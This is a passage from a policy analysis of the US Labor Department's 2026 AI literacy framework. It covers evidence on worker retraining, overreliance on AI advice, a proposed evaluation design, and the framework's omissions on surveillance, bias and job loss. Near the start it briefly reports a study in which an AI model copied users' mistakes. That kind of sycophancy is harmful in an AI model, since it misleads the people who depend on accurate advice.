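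This is the most encouraging result for the framework, which recommends this kind of practice. But the school's timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also had to leave out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test. Nobody knows whether the 116 who remained would still ask follow-up questions three months later, or whether a 50-year-old job seeker would respond the same way.

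Better prompting can also fail to prevent some errors. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant, both before and after a lesson on prompting. After the lesson, the assistant copied people's mistakes less often and gave better advice, but errors still spread through the conversations. Koyuturk and colleagues concluded that training alone may not be enough and that developers may need to change the systems.

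Knowing the subject helps people resist bad AI advice, but only partly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI system gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the members of the public 76 percent.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a starker case, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The very experienced readers still misread more than half of these mammograms, and an AI literacy course can't give a career changer their years of experience.

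### Why a lesson can increase use more than judgment

The furniture store clerk immediately sees the benefit of a quick AI summary. Checking each summary takes time and helps only when she finds an error. If she doesn't check, she may never hear about the errors, so the tool will seem more reliable than it is. A lesson that gets her started with AI could therefore raise her confidence faster than it makes her more careful.

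Research at Aalto University in Finland fits this explanation. People who used ChatGPT overestimated their performance, and those who knew more about AI overestimated it more than novices did, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. The researchers measured people's AI literacy but didn't teach it, so a course might not have the same effect. Confident people may also be keener to learn about AI.

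Lack of effort only partly explains why people rely on wrong AI advice. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. People got 27 percent right without AI but only 9 percent with it. Paying them for correct answers raised the score with AI to 16 percent. Most tools are much more accurate, so these figures don't describe everyday use, but they suggest that telling workers to try harder won't help much.

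Practice with AI doesn't necessarily build judgment either. In a four-week study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people spotted false claims better while a chatbot helped them, but when they judged new items alone afterward, their accuracy declined over the four weeks. The workforce board's course should therefore include some checking without a chatbot, as its exercises with saved outputs do.

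People also misjudge how often they use AI and whether it helps. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted they would use AI on 33 percent of tasks but used it on 47 percent. The researchers found no evidence that AI saved time or effort on simple tasks. A survey that asks graduates of a course how much time AI saves them could easily overstate the savings.

Workers who get better at catching AI errors can still miss more of them if they also use AI more. Suppose the clerk asks a chatbot for 10 summaries a month before a course. Two contain serious errors, and she catches one. After the course she asks for 30, six contain serious errors, and she catches four. She now catches two-thirds of the errors, up from half, but the store gets two bad summaries a month instead of one. The time she saves might still be worth it, but Arist's claim that the text-message course increases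 AI use is not evidence about this trade-off.

### Selection bias in studies of jobs and pay

In most studies of training and earnings, places weren't assigned by lottery, which makes the results hard to interpret. For example, two cashiers might lose their jobs and hear about a six-month bookkeeping program. One has savings and a sister who can look after her children, so she enrolls. The other needs money right away and takes the first job he finds. A year later, the first cashier earns more, but her savings and her sister's help may explain as much of the difference as the program does.

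Selection bias arises because people who choose training differ from those who don't, often in ways that affect their earnings. Job center staff can add to it by giving places to the people most likely to finish.

Comparing people who take a course with people who don't can greatly overstate how much the course helps. Suppose 70 of 100 people who take a course find work, compared with 55 of 100 who don't take it. The course appears to raise the share who find work by 15 percentage points. But if 66 of the people who took it would have found work anyway, it raised that share by only four points.

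Comparing people's pay before and after training can overstate the training's effect. Many people enroll just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low, and some would have seen their pay recover without any help.

### WIOA training for workers exposed to AI

The most relevant research on jobs and pay concerns people from occupations whose tasks AI can do. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines WIOA-funded job training from 2012 to 2024. The most common of these occupations in its data included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to a Harvard University (2025) interview with one of the researchers. Movers and industrial truck drivers were among the least exposed to AI.

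The researchers compared people who took training with similar people who got only job-search help. For workers from highly exposed occupations, training was worth about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 in 2022–2024.

This result supports WIOA training, but it is only indirect evidence for AI literacy training. The gains came mainly from moves into occupations with less exposure to AI, and less from training that complements AI. An office clerk who retrained as a nursing aide would fit the main pattern, though her training might not have included any use of AI.

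Hyman and colleagues were more cautious in the first version of their paper, from August 2025. They estimated an average return of about $1,470 a quarter and found returns 29 percent lower for people who aimed for AI-intensive work. They also linked the gains to recent years when employers were short of workers, so the same training might be worth less in a weaker job market.

Matching removes only the differences that researchers can see. Administrative records can include a person's age, education and past wages, but not whether she has savings or how badly she wants a new career. The $3,000 figure may therefore be too high.

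Google DeepMind researchers reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026). They examined over 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023 and found that participants rarely moved into work that was harder to automate. Many returned to their old field. Wages often rose, but this may have been a recovery from a temporary drop.

Both studies could be right because they measure different things. The DeepMind researchers measured how routine a job is, while Hyman and colleagues measured how many of its tasks AI could do. A clerk who becomes a packager, for example, moves to a job where AI could do fewer of the tasks but the work is still routine.

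### The record of earlier retraining programs

Randomized trials of job training go back decades, and their results are mostly modest. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998, which WIOA replaced, required an evaluation by 2005, but the government missed that deadline by years. The first results covered the 15 months after random assignment. Heritage Foundation's *Federal Job Training Fails Again* presents them as more evidence that federal training doesn't work. Heritage is a conservative think tank that criticizes these programs, and 15 months is a short follow-up because people earn little while they are in class. Still, later research doesn't show much better results for the average program.

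In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a review of worker retraining programs by its economist Maxim Massenkoff and the independent researcher David Roodman. The review combined 56 randomized US studies (*Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*). Being offered a place in a program raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. Each place cost about $13,000. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), an earlier review of 40 programs for unemployed people, found almost the same effect on employment, an increase of 2.6 percentage points.

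The WIOA study's gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, about 12 times the average in the randomized trials. Part of the gap arises because Hyman and colleagues counted people who took training, while the trials counted everyone offered it, including those who never came. A strong job market also contributed. Selection bias probably accounts for a good part of the rest.

A few training programs, called "sector programs," do much better than average. They train people for one industry with help from its employers. Fain (2026) reports in *No-Regrets Bets*, a newsletter from the news site Work Shift, that some have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. These programs screen applicants intensively and track which skills local employers need. Attempts to copy them have often failed, partly because good relationships with employers can take years to build.

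Roodman and Massenkoff doubt that current programs would be adequate if AI displaced workers on a large scale. Anthropic has an interest here because it sells technology that might displace workers, though a company trying to play down the problem would be unlikely to choose this conclusion. The review also left out apprenticeships and community colleges, two of the main places where the Department of Labor wants AI literacy taught.

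The programs in the review lasted six months on average. If six months of training for a specific job adds about $1,000 a year, a board's six-hour chatbot course is unlikely to raise pay noticeably. The course could still be worthwhile because it costs so little, but its benefits are more likely to be in daily work than in higher pay.

### AI skills on a résumé

An AI course might help people get hired even if it doesn't make them more productive. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed pairs of invented résumés to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the UK and the US, and asked whom they would interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being invited by 8 to 15 percentage points.

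Certificates generally helped candidates little more than claiming the skills did. The main exception was office assistants without a degree, whose chances rose by up to 25 points with a university certificate in AI. These candidates resemble many job center clients, so a board might get more for its money by working with a local college than by designing its own certificate.

The experiment tested the wording of résumés, not the training itself. The recruiters were choosing between fictional candidates and had nothing to lose from a bad choice. The résumés also mentioned skills such as automating workflows, which go beyond basic AI literacy. If every job seeker took the course, listing it would no longer give anyone an advantage.

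### The Stanford review of AI in education

Education researchers have produced far more work on AI than workforce researchers have, but most of it can't establish cause and effect with much confidence. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the field for Stanford University in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), and only 52 of the 1,686 papers in Stanford's collection met their standard for strong causal evidence. Schwartz covered the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026).

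Some of the other papers also tried to test cause and effect. Of the 868 papers new to the latest review, 201 were randomized trials or similar designs, and 32 of those passed. The other 169 fell short on quality or relevance, or failed an initial screening by a language model.

The review covers students and teachers, and mostly examines whether AI tools help people learn subjects such as science. It does not review AI literacy courses for workers. Course designers can still use its main finding, which is that students tend to learn more when they use AI to understand something than when AI does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. Students also often enjoy learning with AI more but don't learn more, much as the Estonian students felt better informed but didn't make better decisions.

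Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit of papers that pool the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 papers found that AI helps, but the auditors found serious flaws in them. These papers are therefore weak evidence when a training provider cites one to a workforce board.

### An evaluation that would test the framework

A good trial could start with people at job centers who want the six-hour course. A lottery would assign half of them to it and half to a six-hour spreadsheet course, so that time with an instructor couldn't explain any difference in results. A lottery is also a fair way to allocate places if more people apply than a center can teach. Everyone would get the same AI tool. Both groups would also need the same help with cover letters, because the board's first session covers job applications, and that alone might get people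 hired.

The researchers should publish their main measures in advance and count everyone, including people who drop out, in the group the lottery assigned them to. The experiment at Gap shows how much this can change the results.

The first measure would be a checking task with planted errors. The board's exercise tells learners to look for errors, so it tests whether they can find them when told to look. Workers usually aren't told, so the trial should also include an ordinary assignment, such as finishing a report for a manager from a page of notes and an AI draft. The draft would contain four false statements, which the researchers would mention only afterward. Some participants should instead get a draft with no errors, to identify people who have learned to distrust everything.

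Participants would do this task soon after the course and again three months later, with different documents. They would also estimate how many errors they had missed, which would show whether the course had made them overconfident. The researchers would know where the errors were, so they wouldn't need an AI model to grade the results.

The second measure would be earnings a year later. States already collect wage records from employers, so the researchers wouldn't need a survey, though the records miss most self-employment.

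Earnings require a far larger trial than error checking does. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

n = 16 × (s / d)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation, or how much results typically vary between people, and *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting. The values of *s* below are assumptions:

| Measure | Variation (*s*) | Effect to detect (*d*) | People per group |
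|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, out of four | 1.2 | 0.5 | 92 |
| Earnings in a year | $20,000 | $1,000 | 6,400 |
| Earnings in a year | $20,000 | $500 | 25,600 |

A single large job center could run the checking task with about ten classes of 20, five on AI and five on spreadsheets. Detecting a $1,000 gain in earnings would take 640 classes and 12,800 people, about 5 percent of the participants the Department expects in the WIOA adult program this year, and several states would have to cooperate. It would make sense to run the small trial first and pay for the large one only if people got better at using AI or checking its output.

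The Department could test its text-message course even more cheaply by making a random half of new enrollees wait a month and texting everyone the same checking questions during that month. Linking the results to earnings would be harder because the Department promised to use people's phone numbers only to deliver the course, so it would need their permission first.

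## What the framework leaves out about workers' interests

The main objection to the framework is that the Department of Labor says very little about the AI that employers use to screen, monitor, schedule and dismiss workers. The Princeton reviewers made a similar point about the text-message course. A trial could show whether a course makes people better at checking AI output, but it couldn't settle this objection, which is about what the course covers.

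### What the text contains

In the framework's eleven pages, the U.S. Department of Labor never uses the words "bias", "discrimination", "surveillance", "union" or "displacement". It comes close to these subjects in a few places:

- Under AI principles, it notes that people choose each system's data and goals, but not that a hiring program can pick up bias from past decisions.
- Under responsible use, it wants workers to know how to report misuse, but it doesn't suggest whom to tell if the employer is the one misusing AI.
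- It recommends teaching managers about AI for "team oversight", with no matching advice for the people on the team.

The framework mentions job security in one sentence, in its passage for workers. The Department acknowledges that "some workers may be concerned about whether AI will impact their job security". It answers that AI literacy can help them work effectively alongside AI tools, become more productive and advance in their careers. It doesn't discuss whether the concern is justified or what workers can do if their jobs disappear, although it tells state and local agencies that AI literacy can strengthen the agencies' re-employment efforts.

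Any eleven-page document has gaps. These ones stand out because the Department had covered nearly all of the missing subjects sixteen months earlier.

### The 2024 principles and best practices

In May 2024, under President Biden, the Department announced principles for AI at work in the newsletter item *AI principles for America's workers*. It added best practices that October. The full document, *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*, sets out eight principles for employers and AI developers. The most important, which the Department called its "North Star," is that workers and their representatives should have genuine input into the AI systems used in their workplace.

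The best practices were fairly concrete. If a warehouse used a program to rank job applications, the Department wanted it to tell applicants in advance and explain in plain language what part the program played in the decision and what data it relied on. The Department also wanted applicants to be able to correct wrong data where feasible, and to appeal to a person. If the program had marked the laid-off warehouse worker down for a two-year gap that was really a typing error, he would have had a way to find out and get it fixed.

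| Subject | 2024 principles and best practices | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, discipline and dismissal | Don't rely on AI alone; explain its role; allow appeals | Nothing |
| Monitoring | Give notice; use the least invasive means; stay out of break rooms | Nothing |
| Scheduling | Keep shifts fair and predictable | Workers can use AI to organize complex schedules |
| Bias | Audit systems before use and publish the results | AI systems reflect human decisions about data and goals |
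| Unions | Bargain in good faith over AI; don't use it to detect organizing | Nothing |
| Job loss | Retrain displaced workers and move them to other jobs where feasible | AI literacy can help workers who are worried about job security |
| Data | Limit what employers collect about workers | Workers should keep sensitive data out of AI tools |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Department wrote the 2024 document for employers and the 2026 framework mainly for people who design training. But the framework also has a passage for employers, and in 2024 the Department also recommended training for everyone from executives to frontline staff. That training would have covered why the employer uses an AI system, how to interpret its output and how to raise concerns about it. Much of the 2026 framework is about interpreting output, but almost none of it is about the employer's purpose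 or workers' concerns.

The 2024 document wasn't binding either. The Department wrote that an employer could commit to the principles without adopting any of the best practices, so workers didn't lose legal rights when the administration changed, but they did lose an official standard that they or their union could point to in an argument with management.

### What happened after January 2025

On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under it and suspend anything that conflicted with a new policy of American "AI dominance". The White House described Biden's approach as overly restrictive and harmful to innovation, according to *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), a note to employers from the law firm Cooley.

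The Department withdrew the best practices within days, Law360 reported. Cooley found that the Department had also removed a bulletin on how employers' use of AI can break wage and leave laws, and a guide for federal contractors on AI and equal opportunity. K&L Gates also reported in *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025) that the Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces discrimination law, had pulled or updated several publications.

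In April 2025, however, the law firm Mintz (2025) cited the best practices as an example of guidance that had not vanished. The firms may have looked at different pages, since a file can stay online after an agency removes the page that links to it. The May 2024 announcement now has a note that its information may not reflect current policies, and the Department of Labor left the 2024 document out of the references in its notice on the framework.

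In the National Employment Law Project's *Trump's rollback of AI guardrails leaves US workers at real risk*, Josh Boxerman of that advocacy group said the change "strips out consideration of civil rights, job quality and the impact on workers". He worried more about AI making jobs worse than eliminating them.

### The testimony of Sara Steffens

Most of what labor organizations have published is about AI at work in general. The most detailed recent example, the *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, never mentions the framework. Steffens is a former officer of the Communications Workers of America and now works for the nonprofit We Build Progress. She was one of four witnesses at a hearing of the House subcommittee on workforce protections on April 15, 2026 (House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, *Building an AI-Ready America*, 2026).

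Steffens's central claim is that AI makes it cheap to watch everyone. Employers have long had cameras and email logs, but nobody had time to go through them all. Software can now combine video, keystrokes and location data into a daily summary for a manager. She gave several examples:

- Burger King is piloting a headset at 500 restaurants in which a chatbot listens to staff and rates their friendliness.
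- Nurses report that AI-generated scores underestimate how sick patients are, which leaves them with too little time and too few staff.
- Programs that measure "idle time" by mouse movements can undercount the hours for which an employer owes wages.
- Amazon has used monitoring software to track union activity.

Employers do use tracking tools and screen applicants with AI, but her figures for how many do so may be too high. Her claim that nearly three-quarters of US employers use tracking tools links to a survey by ExpressVPN, a company that sells privacy software. She gave no source for her claim that more than 90 percent of employers use some form of AI to screen applicants.

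Steffens asked Congress to make employers disclose monitoring software and its purpose, stop them from passing workers' data to brokers, and make it easier to form unions. Workers with a union can already negotiate some of this, and she cited contracts that require disclosure, human review of automated decisions or limits on layoffs. But by her figures only about 10 percent of workers belong to a union, so most workers aren't covered by such contracts.

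Republicans at the hearing were more worried about overregulation and competition from China, according to the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2026). In his opening statement, subcommittee chairman Ryan Mackenzie (2026) stressed that AI helps employers, especially small businesses, use their resources more efficiently.

### Other labor organizations

No major labor organization has directly criticized the framework, but an official at the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, has criticized the course based on it. Lauren McFerran, who directs the federation's technology institute, told NPR she doubted that learning to prompt a chatbot would make anyone's job better or safer. She also called it "misleading at best" to present fact-checking as the main concern. Workers have other questions, such as whether they are training a product that will replace them, or whether their boss will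 now expect ten times as much work.

Stockton, replying for the Department, said the course was only a starting point and that the Department was talking with unions about joining its AI Workforce Hub. The AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and National Nurses United told NPR they had not yet heard from the Department about the hub.

A set of labor principles on the website of the Minnesota House of Representatives calls for training programs that unions and employers run together, including Registered Apprenticeships, and warns against "low-quality band-aid training programs." The Department also favors apprenticeships, so its disagreement with unions is partly about who designs the lessons.

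Labor groups have put more effort into legislation. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) is a letter whose signers include the AFL-CIO and the Service Employees International Union. The signers asked Congress to set minimum protections that states could exceed, but didn't mention AI literacy or training. FedScoop reported that in April, Representatives Kelly and Fitzpatrick made a bipartisan appeal for "worker-centered guardrails" in federal AI policy, which the AFL-CIO's president praised.

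### What researchers would add

In *AI Literacy: An Exercise in Power-Knowledge*, Lund and Teel (2026) of the University of North Texas compare the framework with three others, from Penn State University, UNESCO, and the OECD and European Commission. They argue that all four treat the learner as a careful consumer of AI output who asks whether an answer is accurate. In their terms, someone with more agency also asks whose interests the system serves, what its training data leaves out and how to influence the rules for using it.

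This describes the Department's framework well, but the paper groups together documents that differ a good deal. The OECD and Commission framework, for example, has pupils study how companies use AI to shape workers' behavior. Lund and Teel also think the omission reflects the interests of institutions that typically build AI systems themselves. That explanation doesn't fit a labor department. Their proposed curriculum, which includes lessons on the political economy of AI, would be hard to teach in a six-hour course at a job center.

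Zhang and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Workers' Perspectives on AI Training for Responsible AI Use*, offer something more practical. In July 2024, Zhang ran a workshop for 39 people from 26 countries who specialized in human resources, labor law, setting standards or training workers, and later interviewed 17 of them. From their answers, the researchers drew nine topics for AI training. Most of the nine overlap with the framework, but the last three are missing from it:

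- how AI at work may affect employees' rights
- how to use a grievance process to challenge an AI-driven decision
- how to protect workers' own data, as well as the employer's

The study predates the framework and so does not evaluate it. Its participants were specialists, and the researchers acknowledge that they had linked the workshop's scenarios to workers' rights. Cashiers without such prompting might have chosen other topics.

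Training can teach workers about rights and procedures, but someone else has to provide them. Most of the participants had little interest in learning to detect hidden monitoring, and one said that recognizing it comes "too late, because you should have been informed". A lesson on challenging an AI decision is also of little use if the employer has no process for challenging it.

### Replies to the objection

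Supporters answer that the framework is a baseline skills document. The Department never presents it as a policy on AI in employment. In *Advancing AI Literacy in the US Workplace*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2026) praises the framework as "unashamedly instrumental." She argues that workers are already using AI, sometimes badly, and can't wait for a broad program on its social effects. One of her examples is a Deloitte report to the Australian government whose invented citations cost the firm up to A$300,000 in fees.

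A short course on checking sources might well have prevented that. But Howell goes further, arguing that the risks come from inappropriate use and that education is therefore a better remedy than regulation. Education works when the person taking the course is the one making the mistake. An applicant can't fix a biased hiring program by taking a course, although the recruiter who runs the program might learn to notice the bias.

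The CHRO Association's *AI Literacy Is a Workforce Policy Imperative* also welcomes the framework. The association represents human resources chiefs at nearly 400 large employers. These employers would benefit from better-trained staff and have less reason to want advice on limiting their own use of AI.

The framework covers entrepreneurship and careers in prompt engineering, so it also had room to say that workers should know how to ask whether AI affected a decision about them, and how to challenge that decision. The Department could have added this in one sentence as another example under responsible use, and the workforce board could teach it in ten minutes. This would not require a full account of employment law, which would overwhelm a short course and which a baseline has to leave out.

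Another reply is that other laws already protect workers, which is true of discrimination. Cooley advised employers that federal civil rights, age and disability laws apply to AI hiring tools whether or not the guidance is still online, and that wage law applies to AI tracking. Some states go further, such as Illinois, which bars employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination.

Workers have less protection against monitoring. According to Steffens, no federal law requires employers to tell staff that they are being watched, though New York, Connecticut and Delaware require it. Enforcement has also weakened. The National Employment Law Project's *Worker Policy Watch* reports that President Trump rescinded the order under which the Department enforced civil rights protections for employees of federal contractors, about a fifth of US workers. Those workers can still complain to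 the EEOC. Steffens reported that the National Labor Relations Board, which protects the right to organize, had a backlog of more than 15,000 cases.

A worker also has to suspect that a program treated him unfairly before he can complain about it, so the existence of these laws is a reason to mention them in a course.

The administration also argues that skills serve workers' interests directly by helping them find and keep jobs. *DOL Releases AI Literacy Framework*, by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, describes a "worker-first AI agenda" of skills, retraining and research on job losses. The résumé experiment gives this argument some support, since recruiters preferred candidates who listed AI skills, but retraining programs have had modest results. Even so, AI skills that help a person get a job don't stop her employer from using a scheduling program that changes her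 shifts every week.

### Who is responsible for AI-assisted work

The Department says workers remain responsible for what they produce with AI. That rule was fair to the furniture store clerk, who had time to read all twelve complaints, but it would be less fair if her employer required her to use the tool and set the pace of her work.

Suppose a customer service worker at a store used to answer 60 complaints in an eight-hour day. The store gives her a chatbot that drafts each reply in seconds and raises her target to 160, which leaves three minutes for each. Reading the complaint, looking up the order and correcting the draft takes five minutes, so she can properly check only 96 replies a day and the other 64 go out unchecked. If 5 percent of the drafts contain a serious error, about three bad replies reach customers every day, however careful she is.

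The clerk is responsible for the 96 she checked and may also be responsible for choosing which ones to check, since a complaint about an injury should come before one about a late cushion. But whoever set the target chose to send out the other 64 unchecked.

The Department's rule is fair when workers have enough time to check the AI's output, know enough to recognize a mistake, and can reject the output without being punished. All three conditions depend at least partly on the employer, but the Department's advice to employers doesn't mention time for checking.

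In 2024, the Department put more of the responsibility on management. It wanted employers to set up AI oversight that answered to the organization's leaders, and to consider piloting a system with workers' input before using it widely. A one-week pilot at the store would have shown that a proper check takes five minutes.

The framework doesn't change who is legally liable. A US employer is generally liable to customers for mistakes its staff make on the job. The rule matters more inside the workplace, where a manager could cite it to discipline the clerk for an error she had no time to catch. Her best protection is probably to put the numbers in writing and ask which replies she should leave unchecked.

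### Whether AI literacy answers displacement

AI literacy can help a worker whose job is changing, but it does less for one whose job is disappearing. If AI lets each of a store's ten clerks do two and a half times as much work, and the total amount of work stays the same, the store needs only four of them. Training all ten may affect which four stay, but six still have to leave.

Nobody knows yet how common this will be. An explainer attached to Steffens's testimony, which she wrote with Katherine Eyster for the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center in 2025, says that entry-level employment has declined in jobs more exposed to AI. Newer studies give a mixed picture:

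- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.
- In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount hasn't discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026).
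- In Canada, the national statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

Layoffs are just as hard to interpret. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it did contribute. In March, Axios reported that job losses so far had come largely from companies reorganizing around the promise of AI rather than from AI itself.

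If that is right, it weakens the Department's answer to workers who fear for their jobs. A clerk can't save her job by writing better prompts if her employer cuts it expecting AI to replace her. If AI's main effect is that companies hire fewer beginners, AI literacy may help a graduate compete for an opening, but it doesn't create more openings.

### Policies beyond training

The administration's main proposal for people who lose their jobs to AI is the rapid retraining in its AI Action Plan. In their explainer, which cites research from Brookings and Equitable Growth among others, Eyster and Steffens call training necessary but insufficient. They argue that most programs are underfunded and don't reach the workers most at risk, and they would add several other policies:

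- **Wage insurance** would replace part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A clerk who went from $45,000 to $35,000 a year might receive half the difference, $5,000 a year, for a limited time.
- **Portable benefits** would stay with workers when they change jobs.
- **Stronger unemployment insurance** would give people more time to look for a suitable job or finish a longer course.
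- **Tax changes** would put the same tax rates on employing people as on owning the technology that replaces them, so that the tax system doesn't favor automation.
- **Rights over automated decisions** would include an explanation, an appeal and human review of hiring, discipline and dismissal.

Wage insurance would help the six clerks who have to leave, whether or not they learn to use a chatbot, and rights over automated decisions would help the four who stay. AI literacy provides neither protection, but it would make both groups more useful to an employer, so the policies compete only for funding.

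Policies that protect workers also have drawbacks. Wage insurance could be expensive if many people lost well-paid jobs at once. A higher tax on automation could discourage employers from using machines that take over dangerous work, and a shop with eight employees would find formal appeals harder to run than a large company would.

Most of these policies would need an act of Congress, which helps explain why the Department started with training. The Department wouldn't need one to give advice on notice, explanations and appeals, since it did so in 2024 under existing law. It could include a short version of that advice in the next edition of the framework.
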